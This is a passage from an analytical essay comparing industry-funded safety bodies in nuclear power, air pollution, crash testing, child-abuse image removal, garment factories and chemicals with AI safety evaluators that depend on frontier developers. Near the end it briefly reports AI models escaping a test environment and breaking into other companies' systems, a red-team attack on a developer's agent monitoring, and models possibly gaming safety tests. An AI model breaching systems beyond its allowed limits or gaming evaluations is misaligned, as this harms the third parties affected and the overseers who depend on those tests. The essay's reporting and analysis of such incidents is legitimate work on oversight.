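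Changes in ownership probably explain some of the later progress. From the late 1990s, about half of America's reactors passed from companies whose prices the government regulated to companies that sold power in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the two groups over time and found that safety improved after the sales. INPO can't explain the difference, since both groups belonged to it. But the typical number of shutdowns had already fallen to zero by 1998, so most of the earlier improvement can't have come from the sales.

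Both findings fit a simpler explanation, that a safe reactor makes more money. Each unplanned shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to the INPO executive Camacho interviewed. If INPO prevented one per reactor every ten years, it would roughly pay for itself. Drinkaware's funders, by contrast, lose sales if it succeeds.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether INPO's industry-paid inspectors can be impartial, and the public cannot see the grades. INPO's inspections also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did the NRC. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining.

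Having two sets of inspectors is still a safeguard. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. That may be changing, as Camacho reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections and that its chairman justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. INPO has never had to work with a weaker regulator and an industry partly outside its membership, so its record is weak evidence of how it would cope.

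### Research on air pollution

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies what air pollution does to people. The US Environmental Protection Agency and car and engine makers set it up in 1980, when each side distrusted research the other had paid for. The two sides have usually split its core budget equally. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor President Nixon had fired during the Watergate scandal.

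One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the institute's studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews each finished study and publishes its criticisms alongside the results. The institute publishes unwelcome results too, and it takes no position on what the government should do about them. The biggest difference from the Council for Tobacco Research is that the companies share control of the agenda with a regulator that wants to know about harm.

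It is best known for checking two studies it had not commissioned. In 1993 researchers at Harvard reported that death rates were 26% higher in the dirtiest of six American cities than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. Another team used American Cancer Society records on about half a million adults and found that death rates were 17% higher in the most polluted areas than in the least polluted. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on both when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups attacked the studies and demanded the raw data, which contained confidential medical information.

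Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa checked the records against the original files, repeated the calculations and tried many other statistical models. In 2000 it reported gaps of 28% and 18%, almost the same as before. But it also found that pollution seemed to do more damage to people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide explained part of the effect in the larger study. Carmakers had helped to pay for the reanalysis, which made expensive regulation harder to attack.

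This is excellent evidence of independence, but only indirect evidence that the institute reduced harm. The government had set the limits three years before the reanalysis appeared, so the institute can't have caused them and at most made them easier to defend. The outcome might also have been different with industry money alone. German carmakers funded a research group without a government partner, and in 2014 it paid for an experiment in which monkeys breathed exhaust from a car that Volkswagen had rigged to run cleaner in tests. The carmakers closed the group in 2017.

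### Crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American motor insurers have funded since 1959, crashes cars into barriers and grades how well the cars protect their occupants. It isn't strictly a harm-minimization body, since insurers don't make cars, but it shows what an industry may pay for when harm costs it money. It publishes the grades, and carmakers advertise the good ones, though it cannot order a carmaker to change anything.

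The institute's researchers found that drivers of cars rated good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For its original side test, the figure was 70%. Careful drivers may choose well-rated cars, which would make the tests look more useful than they are. Cars would have become safer even without the institute, because the government has its own safety standards and has published crash ratings since the late 1970s.

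In 2012 the institute began testing what happens when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle, and carmakers strengthened that corner. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver's-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. Both sides of a car have the same regulations, buyers and engineers, so the driver's-side test very probably caused most of the difference. The results also show the weakness of voluntary ratings, because companies improve what the tester measures. The institute began rating passenger protection soon afterwards.

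Insurers' interests don't perfectly match the public's either. They can recover the cost of crashes through higher premiums, and critics of speed cameras complain that insurers gain when a fine lets them charge a driver more. But once an insurer has set its premiums for the year, it keeps more of that money if fewer customers crash.

### Child abuse images on British servers

In August 1996 London's police sent British internet providers a list of discussion groups that carried images of child sexual abuse and warned that they might prosecute companies that did not remove them. The providers set up the Internet Watch Foundation that autumn. Internet companies still supply most of its money, through membership fees based on their size. Its analysts check suspected images, tell British hosts to remove illegal ones and alert police and partner organizations abroad. Members can block images and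 web addresses on its lists.

In 1996 Britain hosted 18% of the child abuse material that the foundation knew about. Since 2003 the share has been below 1%, and British hosts now often remove material within hours of a notice. This is an impressive change, but a share can also fall because the total rises. If the amount on British servers had stayed the same while the foundation found eighteen times as much worldwide, Britain's share would have dropped from 18% to 1% without any removals. Much of the material is now on servers in other countries, such as the Netherlands, where British users can still reach it unless their provider blocks it.

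The figure is therefore good evidence that Britain became a difficult place to host these images, but only weak evidence that fewer children suffer abuse. Much of that change is due to the criminal law, since a host that ignores a notice risks prosecution. It also helps that removing the images costs a legitimate company very little revenue.

The foundation's power to block has also caused problems. In 2008 it added a Wikipedia page to its blocklist because of a rock album's cover, and this disrupted access to the encyclopedia for many British users. The foundation reversed the decision within days, and no court was involved in either the listing or the reversal.

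### Safety in garment factories

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working for clothing brands had visited factories in the building but had not warned about its structure. Within weeks, brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It became the International Accord in 2021 and later expanded to Pakistan.

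Brands can choose whether to sign the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety, but their promises are legally binding once they do. They pay according to how much they buy from Bangladesh, and unions have as many votes as the brands on the committee that runs the agreement. Engineers inspect the factories and publish what they find. If a factory refuses to make repairs, every brand that has signed must stop buying from it. The unions can also take brands to arbitration, and did so with two in 2016. One of the two settled for $2.3 million, most of it to pay for repairs.

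The engineers inspected about 1,600 factories. By 2020, when a local body took over the inspections in Bangladesh, the factories had fixed more than 90% of the dangers found in the first round. Repairs are an indirect measure of lives saved, but a much closer one than the number of leaflets handed out. The covered factories have had no disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza since, but a boiler explosion in one of them killed 13 people in 2017, and the inspections had not included boilers.

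A rival scheme with weaker contracts reported similar results, which is the main reason to doubt that binding contracts made the difference. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies created the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which did not give unions an equal share of control. When it closed in 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Both schemes inspected buildings, published results and cut off factories that refused to cooperate, so the threat of losing customers may have mattered more than the unions' right to sue. But many factories supplied members of both schemes, and the Alliance might have been less strict without a tougher competitor.

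An experiment supports the idea that the buyers' threats worked. The economist Laura Boudreau arranged for the Alliance to enforce a Bangladeshi law on worker safety committees at 84 factories, starting with a randomly chosen group. That group complied more with the law than the factories still waiting their turn, and some measures of safety improved slightly.

### Responsible Care: shared reputation without penalties

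The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt six codes with more than 100 practices. A code might tell a company to keep reducing waste, but the company decided by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. A member of the association's board called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any company for poor performance.

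#### Pollution

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so they could follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

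The companies that joined polluted more than others of their size and type. In the main analysis, they also improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction. But after 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace.

King and Lenox did not conclude that membership made companies worse. The negative effect was no longer statistically significant when they compared the same companies before and after joining or leaving, though few companies did either, so this comparison relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members. The safest reading is that membership did not speed up improvement.

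A remaining difficulty is that companies choose whether to join Responsible Care. If those with the hardest pollution problems are the keenest to join, a useful programme will look useless. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses this by using reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if a new rule makes a company clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining now costs the company less. When it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar non-member plants gives a fairer estimate, provided that the work in New Jersey doesn't help the company clean up Louisiana.

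Their final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, which is roughly equal to four years' progress, since pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, most of the analyses showed no clear change, and a few showed air pollution per employee rising by 7–9%. But neither the draft nor the final paper showed the average reduction that the industry had promised.

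#### Accidents

The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) followed 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

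The true effect is probably smaller than 69%. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, gives raw rates of 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 non-member plants. The 69% estimate therefore implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, nearly four times the non-member rate. Members did own bigger and more hazardous plants, but hidden differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. The estimate was also significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. A simpler method that matched member plants with similar non-members gave a smaller but still worthwhile reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 29%.

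Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast convincingly. An accident costs a company money in damages and insurance, and managers can prevent many accidents by being more attentive. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and some of the chemicals in the data were unregulated, so a company gained little by releasing less of them. The programme seems to have worked where it helped companies do what was already in their interest.

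#### Outside certification

An industry representative responded to King and Lenox in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to have its management system certified by an outside auditor.

Critics had wanted this reform, but it made no detectable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no clear effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also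 found no clear effect. A likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had goals and procedures, not whether its emissions had fallen to a particular level, so a company with modest goals could pass.

Yet Responsible Care seemed to help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* examines how much an accident at one chemical company hurt the others. This damage grew after Bhopal and shrank once the programme existed. Companies had joined to protect a shared reputation, and they got some of that protection without cutting pollution any faster than their rivals.

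### Which conditions mattered?

Six features of these bodies might explain why some did better than others. The table gives a rough judgement on each.

| Condition | INPO | Health Effects Institute | Highway safety institute | Internet Watch Foundation | Accord | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders lose when harm occurs | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | From accidents, but little from pollution |
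| Firms suffer for each other's failures | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Payment is compulsory | In practice | No, but half is public money | No | No | Once a brand signs | For association members |
| Outsiders can measure the result | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The body can punish | Yes | No | Only by publicity | Only with the law's help | Yes | Not in practice |
| A regulatory backstop exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

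Responsible Care had a shared reputation to protect, public data on emissions and a regulator in the background, so those three conditions are not enough to make such a body work. It lacked real penalties, and its funders lost little from pollution. King and Lenox thought penalties mattered most and contrasted the programme with INPO, which could turn to the NRC. The accident results suggest that the funders' losses matter at least as much, since the programme had no more power to punish companies for accidents than for pollution.

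The Health Effects Institute did well without either condition, but its job is to produce research that both sides believe, not to persuade companies to pollute less. A separate review committee and a funder with opposing interests are probably more useful for producing such research than penalties. Compulsory payment can also make up for funders' bad incentives, as it did when a legal settlement made cigarette companies pay for the "truth" campaign.

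These conditions come from choosing well-known successes and looking for what they have in common, which can easily produce false patterns. If each condition were present or absent at random, with even odds, the chance that a particular one would be present in all five successes and absent from the one failure is 1 in 64. The chance that at least one would fit perfectly is about 9% with six conditions and about 27% with twenty. None of the six fits perfectly. A list of every industry body with a regulator behind it would include many failures that nobody holds up as models.

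Comparisons within a single body or company are more trustworthy, because much else stays the same. Examples include Responsible Care's different results for accidents and pollution, and the two sides of the crash-tested cars. The power industry provides another. According to the oil spill commission, electricity companies that had fought off regulation of toxic coal ash relied instead on their trade group's voluntary plan, and federal regulators stepped back. In 2008 a Tennessee Valley Authority dam in Tennessee burst and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The same company also runs nuclear reactors, which INPO and the NRC inspect.

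People still copy these models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on finance, education and public health to design evaluators for AI. Copies often leave out the inconvenient parts. The oil spill commission wanted a body like INPO for offshore drilling and warned that it must be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for the industry and had opposed stricter safety rules, but the institute itself set up the new safety body in 2011.

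## How AI safety organizations depend on frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, fund and run the Frontier Model Forum, which makes it the AI industry's nearest equivalent to Drinkaware or INPO. Most other AI safety organizations take much less of the developers' money, and some take none. But nearly all depend on the developers in some way, such as through free computing, donations from people who own shares in AI companies, or permission to test a model before its release.

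### Membership

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It concentrates on the gravest risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It has published technical reports on how to test for such abilities and how to use outside assessors. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement could be valuable, because competitors don't naturally share such information. Sharing information through the Forum also has commercial uses. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to exchange information about Chinese companies copying their models.

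The Forum doesn't grade its members or publish comparisons of their safety work, so a member that falls behind the others faces few consequences from it.

In October 2023 the Forum's founders and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, with just over $10 million for outside researchers. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered it at first, which put some distance between the companies and the grants. When Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took over. Gambling research in Britain lost the same kind of separation when the industry's fundraisers merged with the charity that distributed the money. Nobody has shown that the Forum's takeover affected which AI projects won grants. A later round gave about $5 million to 11 projects, on subjects such as biological threats, cyberattacks and the testing of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The companies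 presumably want answers on these subjects as much as anyone does.

The Partnership on AI is older and broader. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 and promised a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members, much as Drinkaware began with equal numbers from industry and health. Universities, news organizations and charities also joined. The partnership publishes voluntary guidance on topics such as releasing large models and labelling synthetic video, and in 2020 it launched a public database of AI incidents.

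Access Now, a digital rights organization, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said that civil society's role there was shrinking, and that the Partnership had not changed the companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted to ban facial recognition for mass surveillance, which the Partnership was never likely to support because it needs the agreement of both campaigners and technology companies. One resignation is weak evidence of capture, since Access Now may have expected the Partnership to campaign more than it had promised to. The complaint still carries some weight because it came from a member and was about results.

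### Direct payment

The largest direct payments so far come from Anthropic. In September 2026 it chose the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test the models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment (how far they pursue the goals their makers intended).

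*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be a better way to pay for independent evaluation, but that neither existed yet.

If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the contract. Its other ties to Anthropic are more worrying, because Accenture sells AI projects to its own clients and would suffer if they decided that Claude was unsafe. Four weeks after the deal, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that an independent evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture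 does not appear to meet the operational condition.

Other direct grants are much smaller. OpenAI offered $10 million for alignment research in December 2023, and in February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. The second grant is better for independence because researchers apply to a public body instead of to OpenAI.

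METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations that frontier developers' employees make or direct. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and customers normally pay for them.

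*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but computing credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. The credits are probably not METR's main weakness. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could pay for a lot of computing if it had to.

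### Money from founders, staff and investors

Developers' founders and investors also pay for safety research, usually through foundations. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay from the newsletter Inside the Black Box, focuses on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that these ties had influenced any grant. It also discusses Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic and is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates developers' safety practices. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times.

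Some of the essay's numbers are unreliable. It gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017, and later as its spending on all causes since 2011. It then describes a pledge by Anthropic's founders, which it values at up to $37.8 billion, as about seven times that total, but $37.8 billion is more than 110 times $336 million.

The essay's claim that some organizations rely heavily on one donor is better supported. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists at least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving to Epoch, a research group that measures AI progress, between March 2025 and October 2026. One grant was $22.7 million of that.

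The essay also overstates how far METR has moved away from the usual donors. METR's own list of funding sources includes Longview Philanthropy and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the essay itself says Tallinn backs. METR's rule excludes money from developers' employees, but METR may still receive some money from Tallinn, an Anthropic investor.

Redwood Research, another safety group, is the essay's example of how fragile this funding can be. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. American charities often record all of a multi-year grant as income in the first year, so revenue can fall this sharply even if no donor has left. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for about two more years at that rate.

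The pledge by Anthropic's founders could create a bigger problem. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably Anthropic shares. If much of this went to safety research, the people evaluating Anthropic would have a financial interest in its share price, even if no donor ever spoke to them.

### Permission to test

METR can replace a lost donor, but only a model's developer can give it access to that model before release. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the developer controls the terms whether it pays the evaluator or only gives it access, and they cite reports of very short deadlines for testing. METR recognized this dependence early. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* listed companies' willingness to give it access among the factors that would decide whether it became a formal auditor.

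Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, has a similar tie to OpenAI. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage in July 2026 and compared it with pre-release versions, which only OpenAI could have supplied.

A company's right to withdraw can also distort what the public learns. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models write out as they work. The companies could ask for redactions but had no power to approve the report. They could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers can't tell whether another company took part at first and then left because it expected unfavorable findings.

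Evaluators can also criticize only the companies that give them access. METR's list of updates from October 2025 to November 2026 has seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and systems, three of OpenAI's, and none devoted to any other developer. A reader who counted criticisms could easily conclude that Anthropic was the least safe company, but it may just be the most open to evaluators.

| Organization | Main tie to developers | What a displeased developer could do |
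|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | They pay for it and run it | Oppose its plans, or leave |
| AI Safety Fund | They supply much of the money | Give no more |
| Partnership on AI | They are members | Leave |
| Accenture | Anthropic pays it and sells to it | End the contract |
| METR | Access and free computing | Refuse access |
| Apollo Research | Access | Refuse access |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI commissioned a set of test problems | Commission no more |

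### Embedded assessments

Most evaluators test a model from outside the company, with much the same access as a customer. Embedded assessors work inside it, so they can also examine training records and security and talk to staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts. In one, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

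That summer METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't question the model involved. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded assessors permanently and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators similar access.

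On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. They also have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes the results, and Anthropic can't veto a report but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

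In mid-November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more for these assessments than for a study of beer labels, because developers release new models every few months and a warning is much less useful after the model launches.

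Both companies can still end these arrangements, and no law yet requires them to let these particular assessors in, although Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with banks is therefore weak, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

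Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing them, and in a field this small it may be hard to find people who understand the models but don't know anyone who builds them. Still, evaluators can judge their friends' work more leniently without anybody noticing, and redaction rules don't address that.

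Charnock and colleagues recommend reports at least every three months and a route for taking serious concerns to the company's board. They also think assessors should eventually be able to go to a government body if the company does nothing. That would give assessors some leverage that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

### What METR has published

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence of how an evaluator behaves when it needs the company's permission. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026, came from an older and more restrictive arrangement. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. They made some minor changes after Anthropic commented but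 kept all their conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

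METR (2026) had similarly agreed in May that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also prepared a second review that took account of planned corrections to Anthropic's report. It published both reviews and recommended the original, so Anthropic couldn't erase the criticism by fixing the report afterwards.

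In November, a third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the private version of the report that the true figure might plausibly be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

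METR studied the speed-up for eleven weeks, with access to internal training data and to researchers who could explain it. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

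Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is believable, and slowing the race between developers may even be good for safety. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of what they would normally check against published data.

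These reviews are decent evidence against capture. A captured evaluator would have little reason to report that its host may have crossed a warning line, or to publish a review that the host had effectively answered. But all three reviews supported the conclusion Anthropic cared about most. The simplest explanation is that the conclusion was correct, and METR gave reasons for it that didn't flatter the company. Nobody has seen how Anthropic treats an evaluator who thinks the risk is high and a profitable model should not be released.

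Published reviews are also a biased sample if companies can block some reviews. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them damning, and the companies veto two of those four. The public then sees two damning reviews out of eight (25%) instead of four out of ten (40%), although every published review is honest. There is no sign that Anthropic ever vetoed a review. Its October promise not to veto any is valuable because it removes that doubt for later reviews.

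Independence can't make up for weak methods, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra warned that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that developers rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Models may also have learned to do well on the tests themselves. If so, an honest assessor could examine everything and still get the answer wrong.

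### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's dealings with OpenAI went worse. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that it kept private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper only after this announcement.

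In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. It then emerged that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could see most of them, with their solutions. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and Besiroglu said it should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems.

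Epoch also withheld the solutions to about 50 problems as a check, which protects well against wholesale cheating. If o3 had memorized the other answers and could really solve only 2% of such problems, it would have got about one of the 50 right instead of 12 or 13. A small unfair advantage, such as 5 percentage points, would be much harder to detect, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems will typically score about 6 points above or below 25% on a set of 50 by chance.

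The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, and on a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers or influenced the choice of problems. The clearest damage was to Epoch's credibility. By accepting a secrecy clause, Epoch let OpenAI announce an impressive score before outsiders knew that OpenAI had paid for the test. Even if every number was right, this was capture on a small scale, because the clause served the funder at the expense of the people relying on the benchmark.

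### Whether any of this reduces harm

Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the AI Safety Fund has published an estimate of the harm it has prevented. They report activity, such as papers, grants and agreements. But the harms they worry about most haven't happened, and evaluators can learn very little from the absence of a catastrophe. If the chance of one were 1% a year, a decade would pass without one about 90% of the time. If safety work halved the risk, that would rise to about 95%, a difference that would be hard to detect even with decades of records.

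Intermediate measures, such as the number of weaknesses found, are more practical. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and METR and Redwood employees found more in OpenAI's that autumn. These weaknesses resemble the dangers that engineers found in Bangladeshi garment factories. But the factory inspectors also published how many dangers had been fixed. Until AI developers publish how many weaknesses they have fixed, readers can learn little about safety from the number found.

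The most concrete benefit so far came almost by accident, when Anthropic was preparing transcripts to share with METR and found a break-in by its models that it had missed. In July 2026 it had disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests, which it found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling the transcripts for METR in August noticed that this search had missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. METR didn't find the break-in itself, but Anthropic might not have found it without having to prepare records for an outsider. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

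## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not

The case for distrusting AI safety organizations, based on what happened with alcohol, gambling and tobacco, rests on four claims. The first is that AI companies can withdraw money or access that these organizations need. The second is that the companies' support steers research towards questions that don't threaten sales. The third is that the organizations' visible work makes governments less likely to pass laws. The fourth is that the companies profit from the harm, so they don't really want it to fall. The evidence supports the claims about access and research topics, and gives weaker support to the claim about laws. The claim about profit fits some everyday harms but mostly doesn't fit catastrophes.

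### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which circulated in 2020, is the best-known comparison of how tobacco and technology companies fund universities. It covers 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Abdalla and Abdalla could trace the funding of 149 computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and 52% of them had received money directly from one of the companies. Of the 33 researchers with traceable funding who had published on AI ethics, 58% had received direct funding, and 97% had some financial tie, counting student fellowships and past jobs.

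Those numbers are less damning than they look. Abdalla and Abdalla could not trace the funding of 16 other ethics researchers, and *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) repeats the 97% figure without mentioning this. An old internship is also a weak tie. Of all the traceable AI researchers, 58% had received direct funding, the same share as those who wrote about ethics, so the companies don't seem to have singled out the people most likely to criticize them.

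Abdalla and Abdalla don't accuse tech companies of trying to distort research, because the tobacco companies' intentions came to light only through lawsuits. They admit that they chose the comparison with tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues had trouble seeing how funding could sway them. That reaction may be a good way to get academics' attention, but it isn't evidence about AI.

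*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies the comparison to legislation, warning that companies can delay laws by demanding more evidence. It presents three anonymized quotations and invites readers to guess which concern AI. They come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and a 2024 letter against a Californian AI bill. The quotations do sound alike, but people also ask for more evidence when the evidence is thin.

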